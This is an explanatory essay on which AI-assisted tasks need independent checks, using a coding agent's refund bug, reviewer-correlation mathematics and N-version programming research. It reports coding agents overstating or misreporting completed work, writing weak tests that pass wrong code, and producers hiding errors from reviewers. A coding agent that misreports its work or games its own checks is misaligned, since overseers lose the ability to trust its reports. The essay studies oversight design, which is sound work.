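# Which AI-assisted tasks need an independent check, and which can be left to self-checking

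## What makes a check on AI work independent

AI systems write software, analyses and documents faster than people can read them, and now do much of the reviewing too. The value of such a review depends largely on its independence, the degree to which the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the errors in the work and to the misses of other reviewers. Independence has several sources that are easy to confuse.

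An online shop wants to let customers return one item from a larger order. The owner asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) to refund "the price of the item". The agent finds a price field in the order record, writes code to refund that amount, writes and runs six tests, and reports that refunds work and all tests pass. But the field holds the list price, so a customer who bought a €100 coat with a 30% voucher paid €70 and will get €100 back. None of the six tests includes a voucher, because the agent that mistook the list price for the price paid also decided what the tests should cover.

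In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, most overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes even when the agent had made real edits and tests had passed. One agent reported that all its tasks were complete after two tests on database indexes had passed, although its code skipped the indexes for a whole class of tables.

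Passing tests are weak evidence that code works when the agent wrote the tests itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents build software features in stages and scored each stage with tests the agents never saw. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Some agent-written tests exercise the right behaviour but expect the wrong result, as in the refund case. Others are too weak to catch errors. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a model's tests for a mail-handling function that would still pass if the function only returned zero. Agents also often test the wrong thing. In 75.3% of the failed runs that *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined, the agent had skipped the path a user would take or had checked a helper or stand-in instead.

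So someone or something else should look at the refund code. The producer is whatever made the output, which here is the agent and elsewhere can be a person working with a model. The reviewer is whatever checks the output, and it can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it passes wrong output, and then the shop overpays. It raises a false alarm when it rejects or flags correct output, which causes a delay and takes up someone's afternoon. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *Best practices*, the AI developer Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that acting on all of them fills the code with needless precautions.

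### Who could look at the refund code

The shop owner has roughly seven options, in order of distance from the producer.

| Check | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Self-check in the same conversation | The owner asks the agent to look over the change it has just made |
| Fresh-context review | A new session of the same model gets the code, without the conversation behind it |
| Review within the model family | Another model from the same developer, with a similar design and much the same training, reads the code |
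| Cross-model review | A model from a different developer reads the code |
| External check | A script replays last month's returns and compares each refund with the amount the bank collected |
| Person | Someone who knows the shop's voucher rules reads the change or tries out a return |
| Outside organisation | A firm with no stake in the refund project tests the payment system |

Cross-model review is already a product feature. GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewer that has an OpenAI model criticise the work of Anthropic's Claude models, and GitHub (2026) later added the reverse pairing.

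Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, proposes a shorter scale of checks for statistical offices that use AI-written code. The weakest check uses a fresh session of the same system, the next uses a different provider or model family, and the strongest relies on something outside AI, such as real data with a known answer or a person who had no part in the development. Tam wants at least a different provider or family before an office puts a method into production.

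Distance from the producer is only a rough guide to a check's strength, though. A person who reads the agent's summary and approves it has checked less than the script has. Tests are also hard to classify. A check is external if its verdict does not rest on a model's judgement, and running a test usually qualifies. But in the refund case the value that the test expects came from the producer, so the agent's six tests are a good external check on whether the code crashes but only a self-check on vouchers.

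### Ways to separate a reviewer from the producer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes four dimensions on which a reviewer can be independent of the producer: context, time, role (Song's word is "structural") and model. Song treats withholding the original request as a further modifier that can be added to any combination of these.

Separating the context means that the reviewer never sees the conversation in which the producer made the output. In the refund conversation, the agent decided that the price field was the amount to pay back, so a self-check there starts from that assumption. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), attributes the weakness of such self-checks to this anchoring and to the length of the session. A working session can easily exceed 50,000 tokens (word fragments), while a fresh reviewer typically needs 5,000 or fewer. Giving the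 reviewer the producer's explanation would reintroduce the anchoring. A new session still uses the same model, and teaching slides from UT Austin note that a new context is no smarter than the old one. If the model tends to read "price" as "price paid", it may well do so again. Song's corrected results do not establish that a fresh session beats a single self-check.

The next dimension is time, by which Song means that the review happens in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds on the same output. If the owner asks "are you sure?" after a first approval, the second pass has the first verdict in its context. The name is slightly misleading because the length of the gap doesn't matter, since a new session has no memory of the old one whether a second or a year has passed. Separation in time removes only the pull of an earlier verdict, and any new session provides it automatically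 if it is given no information about earlier reviews.

A reviewer is also less independent if it answers to the producer, as it would if the refund agent launched the reviewer itself with instructions to confirm that the new logic is correct. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* describes one way to separate the roles. The reviewer can read the files but not change them, and it returns numbered findings. The producer must answer each finding once and may push back with evidence. If the two still disagree about a serious problem after a fixed number of rounds, the matter goes to a person. The reviewer is barred from editing because, if it repaired the refund code, nobody would have reviewed the repair. *LoopSkill* (2026), a control system for coding agents, enforces a similar split but explicitly does not claim that it makes the reviewer statistically independent. That caution seems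 right, because when the same model fills both roles, the reviewer can miss the voucher error even under the best-designed procedure.

A reviewer model from another developer may not share the blind spot that misled the refund agent, because it has different weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and usually a different training history. Song cautions that a different model doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors, though the two kinds of reviewer in Song's experiment did find partly different errors. For example, if both developers trained on the same public shop software, in which an order line often has a single price, both models could mistake the list price for the amount paid.

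Withholding the request is the oddest of Song's separations, because it deliberately leaves the reviewer less informed. The owner's phrase "the price of the item" misled the producer and could mislead any reviewer who reads it. A reviewer with only the code has to judge it on its merits, and might ask whether a shop should ever refund more than it was paid. But this reviewer cannot tell whether the code does what the owner wanted. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives an example from an insurer's website, where a status panel fetched fresh data every time it was drawn. The written plan specified stored data, because the older system behind the panel could handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who saw only the code change would have missed this mismatch. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes verification as checking whether a product meets its stated requirements, which a reviewer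 who has not seen the requirements cannot do.

The voucher error can still get through with all of these separations in place. A model from another developer, working in a fresh session without the request, might see six passing tests and conclude that refunds work. Song's scheme covers what the reviewer is and what it knows about the work's origin, but not where its evidence comes from or what it stands to gain.

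Separate evidence means that the reviewer compares the output with something the producer did not make. Tam makes this a condition for adopting a method, and accepts a published benchmark, historical survey data or a calculation by hand. When one tool builds both the method and its test, the same error can enter both and go undetected. In the refund case, both the code and the test used the list price. The bank's records don't share that error, because the agent had no part in them. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) similarly called for independent reviewers to form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. If they had to share a tool with the developers, they were to test it first, in case it masked errors. Even with separate evidence, a check can miss errors in cases it doesn't include.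 If nobody returned a voucher purchase last month, the replay will find nothing wrong.

Independence also depends on who gains from an approval. If a contractor has promised working refunds by Friday and also picks and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to approve the work. The National Research Council's remedy was to have a separate organisation decide what to examine and to keep the reviewers' budget outside the developers' control. But it noted that reviewers far removed from the daily work deliver their findings later.

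Good evidence on incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, re-measured a sample of their readings and later tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their emissions. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditor's work in both groups, so it did not come from hiring more honest people. However, the researchers tested these changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show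 which of them caused the improvement. Better incentives also don't correct ignorance, so an honest auditor of the refund code who has never heard of the vouchers will approve it too.

### Where limited checking should go

The shop doesn't have the time or money to run all seven checks on every change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at one company had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Claude writes about 80% of merged code. AI reviewers relieve some of the pressure, but they cost money, and somebody has to deal with their findings. Time that a person spends checking refunds is also unavailable for checking the login page. Whoever assigns the checks therefore has to decide, for each task, whether the producer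 may check its own work, whether a different model should look, or whether the task needs a test, a proof or a person.

Whether a task needs an independent check depends mainly on four things. A task deserves more checking the more damage an undetected error would do and the harder it would be to undo. The second factor is the effort a check takes. A check that takes little effort compared with producing the work can be routine, while one that amounts to redoing the work has to be used selectively. The third is how well the model finds its own errors on that kind of task, since a good self-check leaves fewer for anyone else to find. The fourth is how much the available reviewers' errors overlap, which researchers express as an error correlation, because a second reviewer that misses what the first one missed adds little.

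So far the refund error has been an honest mistake, in that the agent had no reason to prefer the wrong amount. A producer may have a reason to hide other errors, as when a contractor conceals a skipped step, or when training has rewarded a model for appearing to finish. In small tests, coding agents do not seem to do this often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups tasks with a tempting shortcut, and most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. But self-checking is a weaker safeguard against hidden errors than against honest ones. A producer may find an honest mistake on a second look, because it loses nothing by finding it. A producer with a reason to hide an error has the same reason to pass it when asked to check, and a fresh session of the same model does not help if the reason lies in its training.

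## How much a second check is worth when reviewers share errors

Suppose the shop has one reviewer for the agent's code, and that reviewer passes 20% of the wrong changes it sees (its miss rate). A second reviewer with the same miss rate might catch most of the wrong changes the first let through, or none of them, depending on how often the two miss the same ones.

### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

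Take a wrong output at random and give each reviewer a score of 1 if it passes the output and 0 if it catches the error. The first reviewer's average score is its miss rate, m1, and the second's is m2. Multiplied together, the two scores give 1 only when both reviewers miss, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the error correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)). So:

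chance that both miss = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same product-plus-covariance result for two programs that guard a nuclear reactor. Either program can order a shutdown, so the protection fails only if both programs fail.

With miss rates of 20%, the first term is 4% and the square root is 0.16. Independent reviewers (ρ = 0) both miss 4% of wrong outputs, and reviewers with ρ = 0.4 both miss 10.4% (4% plus 6.4%). Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, the first reviewer misses 200. An independent second reviewer catches 160 of those, a marginal catch rate of 80%, while the correlated one catches only 96, or 48%. Someone who tested the correlated reviewer on its own would measure an 80% catch rate and wrongly expect the same here.

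A reviewer that misses more errors can therefore be the better choice for the second check. With a second reviewer that misses 35% of errors but whose misses have a correlation of 0.1 with the first reviewer's, 8.9% of errors get past both, compared with 10.4% for the reviewer that misses 20% at a correlation of 0.4.

### When a second check pays for itself

A further check is worth adding when

(chance an error survives so far) × (marginal catch rate) × (loss per error) > cost of the check + cost of its false alarms

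The left side is the expected loss that the second check prevents. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, each check misses 20% of errors, and a second check costs $2 per output. The first check then leaves an error in 2% of outputs. Ignoring false alarms, an independent second check catches an error in 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of outputs, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than $125. At ρ = 0.4, it catches an error in only 0.96% of outputs, and the threshold rises to about $208.

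| Error correlation | Both miss | Marginal catch rate | A $2 check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | $125 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% | $156 |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% | $208 |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 24% | $417 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | never |

If an error costs enough, almost any check is worth its price. At $10,000 per error, the reviewer with a correlation of 0.4 costs $2 per output and prevents $96 of expected loss. The independent reviewer would prevent $160, so it would save more overall even at $60 per output. For expensive errors, it is often more useful to compare a check with whatever else the same money could buy than to ask only whether the check is worth paying for.

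False alarms can matter more than the price of the check. If the second reviewer wrongly flags a tenth of the correct outputs, and each false alarm costs $15 of someone's time to resolve, the added cost is $1.35 per output. The thresholds rise from $125 to about $209 for the independent reviewer and from $208 to about $349 for the correlated one.

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. Its controller estimates how much each unused reviewer would add to the existing verdicts, divides that by the reviewer's cost, and stops when no remaining reviewer is worth using. The paper compares three ways of allocating roughly 5,120 reviewer calls, scoring each by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong outputs). One call on each of 5,120 items gave 60.5%, and five calls on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8%. The controller averaged 3.4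 calls on about 1,500 items and reached 65.4%. The gains are small, and they required leaving most of the items unchecked.

### From two reviewers to a panel

So far a single objection has been enough to stop an output. With many reviewers, that rule stops too many correct outputs. If nine independent reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs, at least one will object to 61% of them, so larger panels usually vote instead.

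The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and nine give one 98% of the time. Both conditions matter. When Hu and colleagues simulated reviewers that were wrong 65% of the time, taking a majority of five made the verdicts worse by 12 percentage points. With reviewers that were usually right, voting added 11 points when their errors were independent, and the gain shrank to nothing as the errors became fully shared.

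The effective number of votes expresses the loss from shared errors as a smaller panel. Averaging k independent votes divides their variance (their random scatter) by k. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)ρ, so k correlated votes are as steady as this many independent ones:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

At an error correlation of ρ = 0.4, two reviewers count as 1.4 independent votes, five as 1.9 and nine as 2.1. Adding more reviewers can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which here is 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on one task, which made the nine worth about 2.2 votes.

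The general point long predates language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. The effective number of votes measures how steady the average vote is, but it isn't enough to predict how often the majority will be right, which depends on why the reviewers err together.

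### Why separately built systems fail together

Two reviewers can share errors even if they have never been in contact. Software engineers found this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models have made programs cheap to write. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that the versions would fail independently.

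Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that writing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs that might be written for the job that would fail on x. Later authors call this the input's difficulty. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was probably hard, which makes it likelier that the other program failed too.

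They illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of throws instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with errors in place of inputs. Suppose four fifths of errors are easy and the rest are hard, and each reviewer misses 7.5% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20% of errors overall. Two reviewers working separately both miss 10.25% of errors, so their misses have a correlation of 0.39. The first reviewer catches 80% of all errors, the second catches 49% of those left, and a third catches only 33% of the remainder, because nearly all of those errors are hard.

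Voting does even worse on these errors. A single reviewer misses 20% of them, a majority of three misses 17%, and a majority of nine misses 18%. As the panel grows further, the miss rate climbs back towards 20%, because most reviewers are wrong on the hard errors and a bigger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee give their own example, in which seven versions do best and adding more increases the failure rate. In another of their examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when inputs vary in difficulty. They made up the difficulty figures in both examples because nobody had measured any.

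Philosophers who study Condorcet's theorem have run into the same obstacle. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, conflict with each other, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is an artefact of unjustified premises. The hard errors show how the conditions can conflict, because reviewers err independently on them but each is wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann still defend the milder conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but with a fifth of errors this hard, that conclusion also fails beyond three reviewers.

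### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

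Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so contact between students does not explain them.

About half of the 45 faults the tests exposed involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but sometimes give different answers at the computer's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways that can happen. The specification was clear on both points. The shared faults were generally more obscure than the others.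 Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and ordinary testing remove random slips and leave typical human misconceptions. If they are right, a second reviewer faces a harder set of errors than the first.

The result provoked a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a careless version of the method, because the programs were small classroom exercises with too little testing and no strict development rules. In their own six-program experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

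In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults misses the point, because a vote goes wrong whenever a majority of programs fail on the same input, even if they fail for different reasons. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. They added that the UCLA group had not published failure rates for its six programs or tested whether they failed independently. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ than Knight and Leveson's short specification did.

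Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a NASA-led study that reached the same conclusion, using twenty programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team, and he and Knight both co-wrote the paper.

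The experiment showed that multiple versions can help, although some readers took it to show that they are useless. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from about 7 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100,000. But in their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the threes were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The average improvement is a reason to try a panel, but it does not guarantee that any particular panel will work.

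### Checks that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to reviewers drawn from the same pool, so that what is hard for one is hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops that restriction. If two software versions come from different methods, each input has a separate difficulty for each method. The chance that both versions fail is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the two difficulties. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Miller present this as a theoretical possibility. They found no simple rule for how best to mix methods when three versions decide by majority vote.

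The theory seems to fit checking better than it fits programming, because checks can differ so much in how they work. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to two programs for railway signalling, each with eight planted faults. Of the students who took part, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated what would remain after two checks:

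| Faults remaining after | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, a tester and a code reader together caught more faults than two testers or two code readers, even though the testers were the weaker group. In the second program, testers missed 49% of the faults and code readers missed 44%. The mixed pair also caught more faults in that program than it would have if the two methods' misses were independent. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, while another escaped 28% of the testers and 81% of the code readers. Sixteen planted faults are too few to show how often two methods complement each other this well, and the first program shows almost no such effect.

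Littlewood and colleagues also proved that repeating the same kind of check never works better than it would if the checks missed faults independently, and works worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Their second result is that if two kinds of check are equally good when each is done twice, one of each is better than two of either. For the refund code, this is a reason to replay last month's returns against the bank's records rather than have a similar model do a second reading. When one kind of check is clearly weaker, the theory doesn't settle which pair is better, because a second reviewer can be very different from the first and still miss too much to be worth having.

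### What a single correlation leaves out

In the railway data, the better method depended on the type of fault. Code readers missed 70% of the faults that involved train subroutes (the permitted paths over sections of track), while testers missed 29%. For all other faults, code readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Error correlations can also vary by type. Two models might have nearly unrelated errors on crashes and typing slips but both wrongly treat "price" as the price paid. An average correlation over all coding errors would then make the second model look like a good safeguard against paying customers too much, even though it is almost useless for catching that error.

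The average is most misleading when the errors reviewers share are also the expensive ones. Suppose 99% of errors cost $50 and 1% cost $50,000, so the average error costs about $550. Using the earlier figures, a second reviewer that catches 48% of the surviving errors appears to prevent about $5.30 of loss per output, at a cost of $2. But if it catches only $50 errors, it prevents only 48 cents of loss per output. Calculating the left side of the break-even rule separately for each type of error and adding the results avoids this mistake, but it requires a separate estimate of the catch rate for the rare, severe type.

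Counting faults can mislead in the same way. The 2001 review cites an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A check that caught all of those would find many faults but barely reduce how often the systems failed.

With more than two reviewers, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to work out how often they all miss the same error. Imagine three reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, with no correlation between any two of them. If they were fully independent, all three would miss the same 0.8% of errors. But the pairwise correlations could also be zero if the third reviewer missed every error that the first two both missed. All three would then miss the same 4% of errors, as many as the first two miss together, so the third reviewer would add nothing. Eckhardt and Lee had a related doubt about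 describing a whole system with a single correlation, because the chance of failing together probably varies from input to input.

These quantities also have to be estimated from data, and there is too little data when errors are rare. To compare two reviewers with miss rates of 20%, a company could plant 100 known errors and count how many both reviewers miss. It should expect about four if the reviewers are independent and about ten if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. A few hundred planted errors would show this difference clearly. For failures that must almost never happen, the number of tests needed becomes unmanageable. According to the 2001 review, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and each further factor of ten in reliability requires ten times as many. Butler and Finelli, in *The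 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

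## When checking is cheaper than producing, and when it is not

The break-even rule takes the cost of a check as given. The examples used $2, but a check could cost two cents or two million dollars. The shop can replay last month's returns in a few minutes, while finding out whether a new pricing strategy raises profits might take a year.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives other examples of work that takes longer to produce than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether the site works. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, can require searching hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is often much quicker to confirm.

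In other cases, checking takes as much work as producing, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to learn whether it is healthy.

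The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, because a visitor can see that photos load but not that the site leaks passwords. Likewise, the shop owner can press the refund button and see money go back to a customer without noticing that it was €30 too much. A quick check can show that software basically works, but usually not that it is right in every case.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it. He gives five conditions for verifiability: (1) people agree on what a good solution is, (2) a check takes seconds, (3) many checks can run at once, (4) the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and (5) solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Ranking matters less to a reviewer who only has to accept or reject. The agent's six refund tests easily met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, because they passed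 code that overpaid customers.

If Wei's law holds, models will tend to be weakest where checking is hardest, because training gave them the least feedback there. The tasks that most need a check would then also take the most work to check.

Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial, and so is checking a solution to a programming exercise with a thorough set of tests. Wei also notes that a list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but an obscure name still takes some research. Preparation is better value when the check can be reused. If the shop spends $500 on a refund test and runs it on 1,000 changes, the test costs 50 cents per change. If it spends $500 preparing a check for a report that someone writes once, the whole amount goes towards checking one output.

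### Finding a flaw and ruling out flaws

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the belief that checking is generally easier than producing. People often base this belief on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists expect to be true. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy. Wentworth offers a problem outside that class. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

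Several people replied in the comments that a reviewer doesn't have to handle every possible program. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it precisely. Likewise, a shop owner who can't tell whether the refund code is right can ask for simpler code. Another commenter would require the producer to supply a proof with the program, and would send back any proof that is too hard to check.

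Another example from the comments shows how much easier such evidence can make checking. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but a reviewer who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is very hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the reviewer only has to multiply them and run a quick test on each to confirm that it is prime.

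Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when a claim covers all inputs, especially if an adversary is searching for one that will fool the reviewer. On this view, secure software is easier to write than to verify, and reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Wentworth's main critic accepted much of this but argued that flaws are often easier to confirm than to find. It can be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm one that someone has pointed out. The critic looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth disagreed, replying that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so the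 apparent rarity of such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. He added that the unreliability of juries suggests ordinary people cannot always judge a flaw even after a lawyer has explained it to them.

Another commenter pointed out a more practical difficulty, which is that users of an AI that keeps finding real problems eventually want to know that none remain, and this is much harder to confirm. In the refund case, one receipt showing €100 paid back on a €70 coat proves that the code is wrong, but checking a thousand correct receipts could still miss a bug. An objection that comes with evidence is therefore much easier to check than an approval.

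How much this matters depends on what the owner needs. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging is usually easier than making, with exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Choosing a smartphone, in Leike's example, is much easier than building one. A buyer can tell which phone is nicer to use, but a buyer who cares whether the phone secretly records conversations needs a different check, because that is closer to Wentworth's kind of question.

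### Why some checks are hard

"Hard to check" covers several different problems, and a second AI reviewer helps with some of them much more than others.

| Obstacle | Example | What a second AI reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A long proof that an expert would need days to read | Possibly a lot, if it catches errors that the first reviewer missed |
| Delay | A pricing strategy whose effect on profits will show in six months | Objections to the reasoning, but not the outcome |
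| Taste | The tone of an apology to customers | Another opinion |
| Concealment | Code in which a contractor has hidden a way to skip payment | Some protection, if the contractor cannot predict what it will examine |

Cost is the easiest of these to reduce, because a cheaper reviewer or better evidence from the producer can replace some of the expert's time. Delay is harder to reduce, because the answer does not exist yet. Two models that approve the pricing strategy may be relying on the same textbook, and even two independent models would only be forecasting. The shop can learn more by trying the new prices on a few products and checking the results in six weeks.

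On questions of taste, the error correlation is mostly meaningless. If one model rates the apology too stiff and another rates it just right, neither is necessarily wrong, and the owner may have to decide. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) separates such subjective tasks from coding, mathematics and web search, where checking is relatively easy. In its web example, a model supplies a link, and the user can click it to see whether the page exists. That is only the easiest part of the check, since the page may not support the claim.

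Someone who wants to conceal errors can choose where to put them, so a reviewer that catches 80% of accidental errors may catch far fewer that were designed to get past it. A catch rate measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how well the reviewer will catch concealed ones.

### When output grows faster than checking

AI has lowered the cost of producing far more than the cost of some kinds of checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long feedback takes to arrive. The two costs divide work into four zones:

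| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

According to the theory, chat, images and short pieces of code were among the first AI products to catch on because people could check them in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can profit from releasing unchecked output while other people bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to check work by doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over, and experts turn their knowledge into training data for the AI that replaces them.

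Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI check AI work is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the producer's and reviewer's blind spots are correlated. Their conclusion assumes that the models miss many of the same errors and that people treat the second model's approval as if it were an independent check.

The damage depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap. With the earlier figures (10% of outputs wrong, each reviewer missing 20% of the errors) and no false alarms, about 1 in 46 approved outputs is wrong after one check. A second reviewer that misses exactly the same errors leaves that rate unchanged, so its approval is no reason for extra confidence. A second check would lower the rate to 1 in 226 if the reviewers' errors were independent, and to 1 in 88 if they had a correlation of 0.4.

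When errors are partly shared, the owner who assumes they are independent is overconfident by a factor of about 2.6, but the second check still removes almost half of the remaining errors. The owner can correct the overconfidence by measuring the correlation and still keep the check, so Catalini and colleagues' warning is too broad on this point.

It applies much better when the second model replaces a person. Suppose the first check misses 20 wrong changes. Someone who knows the voucher rules would catch 18 of them, while the correlated model would catch about 10. Using the model instead of the person would therefore leave about 10 wrong changes rather than 2. Adding the model to the person's review can only help, apart from its cost and false alarms.

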